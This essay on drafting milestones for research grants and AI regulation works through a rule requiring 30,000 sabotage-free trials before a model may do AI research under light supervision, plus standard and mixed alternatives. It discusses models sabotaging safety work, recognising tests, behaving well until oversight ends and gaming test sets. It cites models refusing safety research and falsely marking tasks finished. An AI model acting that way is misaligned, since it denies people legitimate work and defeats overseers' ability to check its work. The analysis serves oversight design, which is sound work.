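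Reputation can also restrain a funder. One that treats researchers unfairly will attract worse applicants next time, so it may use its powers much more gently than its contract allows. This works best if the funder plans to make more grants. AISI has said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Why early failure can deserve payment

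Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) explains how pay affects the choice between familiar and untested work. In his model, a worker chooses in each of two periods whether to use a known method, try a new one or do nothing. The new method is more likely to fail at first, but if it works, the worker can use it again in the second period. Manso found that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward later success. Paying for results in both periods encourages workers to stick with the known method.

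Suppose a foundation offers a research group $300,000 a year for two years. With a familiar method, the group has a 90% chance each year of a modest result worth 1 unit to the foundation. It could instead try a new idea that has a 25% chance of working in the first year. If the idea works, it produces a result worth 1 unit that year and 6 units in the second. If it fails, the group goes back to the familiar method.

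The familiar method is worth 1.8 units over the two years. The new idea is worth about 2.4 (0.25 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 0.9), or 35% more. But if the foundation pays for the second year only when the first produces a result, the group can expect $570,000 from using the familiar method and $375,000 from trying the new idea. It would have to give up $195,000 to do what the foundation would prefer. If the foundation guarantees both years, the group loses nothing by trying the new idea, and a bonus for an important result in the second year would give it a reason to do so.

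Manso also found that it can be right to reward early failure more than early success, because early success suggests that the worker used the familiar method. In the example, the familiar method succeeds in the first year 90% of the time, and the new idea only 25%. A sensible foundation would not pay a bonus for just any failure, since a group that did nothing would also fail, so it needs some way to tell a good attempt from no attempt.

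The best-known evidence comes from American biomedical research. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute funds people rather than projects, reviews them every five years, is lenient at the first review and withdraws support gradually. Its scientists produced about twice as many very highly cited papers as the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. They also produced more papers that did badly, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. But the institute also funded them generously and may have been good at spotting people about to do excellent work, so its tolerance of failure may explain only part of the difference.

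### When should a milestone be strict?

Strict milestones do the most harm when a group depends on one funder, when the time between payments is too short for a new idea to show results, and when only familiar work can be measured. Alignment research often meets all three conditions. A group that has to report progress every month will neglect unmeasured work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, especially if the researchers don't yet know whether that work will succeed.

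A vague standard such as "satisfactory progress" doesn't necessarily solve this. It allows a sympathetic official to accept an honest failure, but researchers have to choose their projects before they know how sympathetic the official will be. If a group thinks there is a 40% chance that its funder will end the grant after a failed first year, it will still lean towards familiar work. Tolerance of failure affects what researchers attempt only if the funder firmly promises it in advance. A funder that wants more exploration should therefore use a simple rule to guarantee the money for a stated period, even if it uses a standard to judge the research at the end.

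Strict milestones suit work whose outcome depends mainly on effort, such as building a dataset, repeating a published experiment or attacking a new system every eight weeks. They also suit theorems, although a funder that pays only for proofs will get few attempts at the hardest theorems.

A funder can also set strict requirements for the work while accepting any outcome. It could require a group to publish its experimental plans before starting, run the experiments and report whatever it finds. Anyone could check whether the group had done so, and a group that did nothing would not be paid. A group could still plan dull experiments, so the funder has to choose researchers and proposals carefully.

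None of these milestones rewards a discovery that nobody planned for. To reward such discoveries, a funder could set aside perhaps a tenth of its budget for retrospective prizes and let independent researchers choose the winners each year. The funder would not have to define the discovery in advance, and would pay only for work that people could already examine. However, the prizes would not cover researchers' costs while they worked, and would influence them only after several years of payments had shown that the money was real.

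## How would one milestone be drafted as a rule, as a standard and as a mixture?

AI developers already use their models for research, including research on whether other models are safe. A model could sabotage that work, for example by planting a flaw in a monitoring tool or leaving an awkward result out of a summary. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that models used for coding, research and safety evaluations could hide misaligned behaviour and undermine oversight.

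A regulator might adopt a milestone that allows a developer to let a model do AI research under light supervision once the risk that it sabotages the work is low enough. In the drafts below, "light supervision" means that nobody checks the model's work before it takes effect. The drafts illustrate how to decide what "low enough" means, though a real regulator would need many more definitions.

### Drafted as a rule

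> A developer may let a model do AI research under light supervision if the model has completed 30,000 trials from Test Set T without sabotaging any of them.

The number comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model sabotages a fraction p of its trials, at random and independently. Its chance of completing one trial cleanly is 1 − p, and its chance of completing n trials cleanly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator wants a model that bad to have only a 5% chance of passing, so it sets

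(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If p is 1 in 10,000, this gives −2.9957 / −0.000100005, or about 29,956 trials. Doctors use a simpler version. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

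| Sabotage rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figures and compares them with eight existing sets of safety tests. The largest has 2,100 items, too few to rule out a rate of even 1 in 1,000.

The rule also has to limit the number of attempts. A developer that could submit 14 equally bad versions of a model would have about an even chance of at least one passing.

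Whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough depends on how many tasks the model does and how much harm each act of sabotage causes. If a developer's models complete a million research tasks a year, that rate allows 100 acts of sabotage, which might be spoiled charts or hidden weaknesses in the next model's safeguards. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that, for AI agents in general, people can use a clean record to put an upper limit on the risk of a long series of tasks only if they also have a model of how much harm failures cause.

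The rule also needs a definition of sabotage, and real tests show how difficult that is to write. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. It varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the model was working on its own replacement, and whether it worked alone. It found no confirmed sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and when working alone they often marked a task as finished without attempting it. A rule would have to specify in advance whether either of these counts as sabotage.

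Souly and colleagues used an AI judge to look for sabotage. It flagged some runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. Even if a judge wrongly flagged only 1 trial in 10,000, a perfectly honest model would have just a 5% chance of passing 30,000 trials. People would therefore have to confirm each flag, which brings some judgement back into the rule.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose Test Set T consists of 1,200 scenarios with 25 variations of each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. Kaur describes a standard, approximate correction, under which each trial counts as 1 / (1 + 24 × 0.1), or about 0.29, of an independent trial. The 30,000 trials therefore count as about 8,800 independent ones, enough to rule out a rate of roughly 1 in 2,900.

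More trials don't help if they are unlike real use. Kaur shows that a clean result on one mix of tasks puts no limit on the failure rate on another, unless somebody can justify an assumption that links them. A model might sabotage its work only when asked to build the monitor that will watch it. If such tasks make up 1 in 100,000 trials but 1 in 50 real tasks, the model has a 74% chance of passing and will then sabotage 2% of its real work, which is 200 times the rate the test was supposed to rule out.

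A model that recognises the trials can cause the same problem. If it recognises nine in ten and behaves well in those, 30,000 clean trials count as only 3,000, and if it recognises all of them, none count. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and format of a real coding product to produce routine test tasks that models could barely distinguish from real use. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. This may be partly unavoidable, though it matters less if equally sensitive tasks in real use would also make the model suspect a test.

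The regulator could count real, supervised research tasks instead. The work would be realistic, but monitors would have to notice any sabotage. If they catch only half of it, the regulator needs about 60,000 clean tasks instead of 30,000. Records can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The company later found another incident in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Even perfect records might mislead, because the milestone permits supervision to end, and a model could behave well until then.

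### Drafted as a standard

> A developer may let a model do AI research under light supervision if the developer has made a strong argument that the model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely, and an independent panel has accepted the argument.

This wording is close to a recommendation in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic expects such an argument to rely heavily at first on what the model cannot do, and to need other evidence as models improve. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic based its case on misalignment on eight main claims, including the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. No number of trials could establish that claim, because trials can only test for threats that someone has already thought of.

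A panel could interpret the British results more sensibly than the rule allows. It might decide that an open refusal is a nuisance but that falsely marking a task as finished is more worrying. It could also consider Souly and colleagues' warning that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it wouldn't be caught. But two good panels could reach opposite verdicts from the same results.

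A small change in wording could also change the verdict. The draft requires the developer to make a strong argument, so a panel that agreed with a report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate, as METR (2026) did in the spring, would have to refuse permission. If the draft required only that the panel believe the risk was low, the developer could get permission based on evidence that other people had collected. The stricter wording seems better here because it gives developers a reason to produce the evidence, although it will sometimes hold back a model that the panel thinks is safe.

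The model may also have helped to produce the evidence in its favour. Anthropic recognises in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends very high standards of evidence in case those systems have manipulated it. The panel could require people, or another company's model, to repeat the most important experiments.

The panel might not need 30,000 trials. Kaur shows that a good attempt to provoke bad behaviour can provide much more evidence than a fixed test. Suppose an expert team finds sabotage in 90% of models that researchers have trained to sabotage, and wrongly reports it in 10% of safe ones. Finding nothing in a new model would then be nine times as likely if the model were safe as if it were trained to sabotage. A second clean result, from a different team starting afresh, would raise this to 81 times. A fixed test to distinguish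 a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 trials to provide as much evidence as one attempt by the team.

These figures depend on the trained saboteurs resembling real ones. If an expert asks a hundred questions, each based on the last answer, that counts as one attempt, so a developer can't inflate the figures by counting each question separately.

### Ways to combine the two

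A legislature can use a rule as a necessary minimum and leave the rest to a judge. For example, a traffic law could set a limit of 65 mph and also require everyone to drive reasonably. Exceeding the limit would be enough to lose a case, and a driver who kept to it could still lose for driving unreasonably.

A safe harbour works the other way round. Everybody must drive reasonably, and the law treats anyone driving below 40 mph as doing so. A driver at 50 can still argue that the speed was reasonable. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate might become a legal benchmark, and a safe harbour would be one way to do this.

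Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would treat a driver below 40 mph as reasonable unless the police could show that this speed was unreasonable, perhaps because the road was icy. The EU AI Act's computing threshold is also a presumption. A presumption in an AI developer's favour may be almost as strong as a safe harbour if the people who would have to rebut it can't see the developer's records.

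An equivalence clause lets people replace a required method with one that is at least as good. Anthropic's policy makes a similar allowance for its safeguards against weapons misuse. The details may change, but the company promises to maintain "equally or more robust measures". The clause is a standard for changing a rule, because someone, in this case Anthropic itself, has to judge what is equally robust.

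Finally, a milestone can fix only the procedure. It specifies who decides, what they may see and when they must answer, as Anthropic's policy does for external reviews, but it doesn't specify what evidence should persuade them.

A single milestone can use several of these devices. This draft combines a minimum, a judged case, an equivalence clause and a fixed procedure:

> 1. A developer may let a model do AI research under light supervision only if the model has completed 3,000 new trials without confirmed sabotage and a panel has accepted a strong argument that the risk of sabotage is low.
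> 2. The developer may use another method instead of the trials if the panel decides, before it sees the model's results, that the method detects planted sabotage at least as reliably.
> 3. The regulator appoints and pays the panel's five members, and the developer may not veto them. Four members must agree, and the panel must publish its reasons within 60 days.

The minimum needs only a tenth as many trials as the rule because it is meant only to stop obviously bad models, and the panel assesses the rest. Running fewer trials also makes a good model less likely to fail by chance. A model that sabotages 1 task in 100,000, a tenth of the rate the original rule allows, has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 30,000 trials, but only a 3% chance of failing at least one of 3,000.

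The other mixed draft is a safe harbour:

> A developer may let a model do AI research under light supervision if a panel has accepted a strong argument that the risk of sabotage is low. The developer need not make this argument if the model has completed 30,000 trials from Test Set T without confirmed sabotage.

Developers would know exactly how to get permission, and the panel could spend its time on unusual cases. But a developer that gamed the trials would never face the panel. The regulator could fix this by turning the second sentence into a presumption, so that the panel could still refuse permission if it found good reason to doubt the result.

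### Could a computer write a rule for each case?

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. They predict a new form of law called the micro-directive. Legislators set a goal, a computer works out what the goal requires in each situation, and the person concerned receives a simple command before they act. The command is as clear as a rule but fits the case as a standard does. In a later essay, *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, they say that a yield sign is like a standard, a stop sign is like a clumsy rule, and a traffic light that responds to traffic is like an early micro-directive.

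Under the research milestone, a regulator's software might read a model's test results, its monitoring records and a description of the proposed work. It could then reply that the model may run experiments alone for six hours but may not edit any monitoring code. A funder could use the same idea. Casey and Niblett also describe contracts in which the parties agree only on broad objectives and software supplies the specific terms when it is time to perform them.

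Casey and Niblett themselves point out that the software needs a very precise goal. A program that only minimised car accidents would set every speed limit at zero, and one that only minimised sabotage would never let a model do research. Somebody would still have to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given risk.

The software also needs data about how past decisions turned out. Casey and Niblett's best example is bail, where a program assessed the risk posed by defendants more accurately than judges did. Courts can observe whether a released defendant flees or commits another crime, but a developer may never find out that a model sabotaged an experiment. If lawmakers can't agree on a goal, Casey and Niblett suggest that the software could predict what past judges would have decided. They accept that this would repeat any bias the judges shared and would not suit areas with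 few cases. A handful of METR reviews of one company would be far too few to base such predictions on.

In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) make a more basic objection. They argue that responsible government requires officials and institutions to make decisions for reasons and to answer for them. If the state merely orders people to obey whatever a program produces, it takes much less responsibility for what the order says, and people can't understand the order as a reasoned public decision. They would allow such programs in some areas of government, within limits set by the rule of law.

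This objection seems strong when a regulator is deciding whether a developer may run a model. A developer that was refused would want to know what to change, and the public would want to know why the regulator had trusted a model that later caused harm. The objection is weaker for a grant, since both sides can agree in advance to accept the software's decision. Casey and Niblett make a good point that officials can abuse their discretion by changing a requirement after someone has acted. But a published rule also prevents that, and people can read it.

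Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* instead predicts that as software gets better at searching past decisions and predicting new ones, people will find standards less uncertain, so the law can make more use of them. This looks like the more practical use of the technology for alignment. A developer could use a program to predict how a panel would receive its argument, and the panel would still decide and give its reasons. But the program would be of little use until panels had published a good number of decisions.

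### Four difficult cases

In the first case, a developer has trained its model on material very similar to Test Set T. The model passes every trial but sabotages 1% of its real research. In the second, researchers have found a reliable way to detect plans for sabotage in a model's internal activity, which makes the trials irrelevant. A safe model passes the new check, but its developer has not run the trials. In the third, the sound model that sabotages only 1 task in 100,000 happens to do so once during its trials. In the fourth, a model has sabotaged 12 of its first 3,000 trials, and the panel is under heavy pressure to approve it before a product launch.

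| Case | Correct decision | Rule | Standard | Minimum plus panel | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test | Refuse | Grants | Probably refuses | Probably refuses | Grants |
| Better method, no trials | Grant | Refuses | Probably grants | Probably grants | Probably grants |
| Sound model, one failure | Grant | Refuses | Probably grants | Refuses | Probably grants |
| Bad model, panel under pressure | Refuse | Refuses | May grant | Refuses | May grant |

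The drafts disagree about the model trained on the test because a perfect score is enough to meet the milestone under the rule and the safe harbour. Under the other two drafts, the panel can ask what the developer trained the model on, but the "probably" depends on the developer having to show the panel its training records. New trials also help, because a model that sabotages 1% of its work would almost certainly fail at least one of 3,000 trials that it did not recognise. If it had learned to recognise the general style of the trials, only the panel could stop it from passing.

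When a better method appears, the rule still requires 30,000 trials that no longer have any purpose, which wastes time and money but isn't dangerous. It would be dangerous if another model passed the trials but the new method showed that it was planning sabotage, because the developer would still get permission under both the rule and the safe harbour. Under the minimum, the panel could refuse permission, and the equivalence clause would also let developers stop using the old trials without waiting for the regulator to rewrite the rule.

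The sound model's failure shows that a strict pass mark can use evidence badly. A model with a sabotage rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 22% chance of failing exactly once in 30,000 trials, while a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 15% chance. A single failure is therefore slight evidence that the model is the safer of the two, yet under the rule it is enough to fail the model. Kaur likewise notes that a single failure can be reassuring if an unsafe model would have produced more.

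A better rule would allow one failure in about 47,400 trials. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still have only a 5% chance of passing, but the sound model's chance of failing would drop from 26% to 8%. The regulator must choose the larger number of trials before testing starts, because adding trials only after a model has failed would give bad models a second chance to pass.

Even then, a panel reading the transcript of a failure could find either a confused attempt to finish a task or a carefully hidden weakness in a safeguard. The second would be alarming however rarely it happened. The panel cannot excuse either under the minimum, so the minimum should be lenient enough that sound models rarely fail it.

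This lack of discretion becomes an advantage under pressure. Suppose each of the five panel members normally has a one-in-five chance of accepting a bad argument. If they err independently, at least four will accept it only 0.7% of the time. If pressure raises each member's chance to three in five, that figure rises to 34%. The voting requirement therefore protects much better against occasional mistakes than against pressure that affects everyone.

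The developer's control over publication also creates pressure. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic, which had a veto, checked their October review, but that review did not decide whether the company could use a model. For its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. A panel with the power to refuse permission would need at least that right. The draft with a minimum goes further and removes the developer's veto, but a determined panel could still misuse the equivalence clause by accepting a weak substitute for the trials. Having to choose the method before seeing the results makes this harder.

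A minimum will also sometimes stop a sound model. If a wrongful refusal costs $50 million, as in the earlier example, a 3% chance of one costs an average of $1.5 million per sound model. If a wrongful approval costs $1 billion, the minimum is worth having if it prevents more than one wrongful approval in about 670 applications. This comparison leaves out the cost of the trials. It also assumes that the minimum stops some bad models that the panel would have approved, which would not happen if every bad model recognised the trials.
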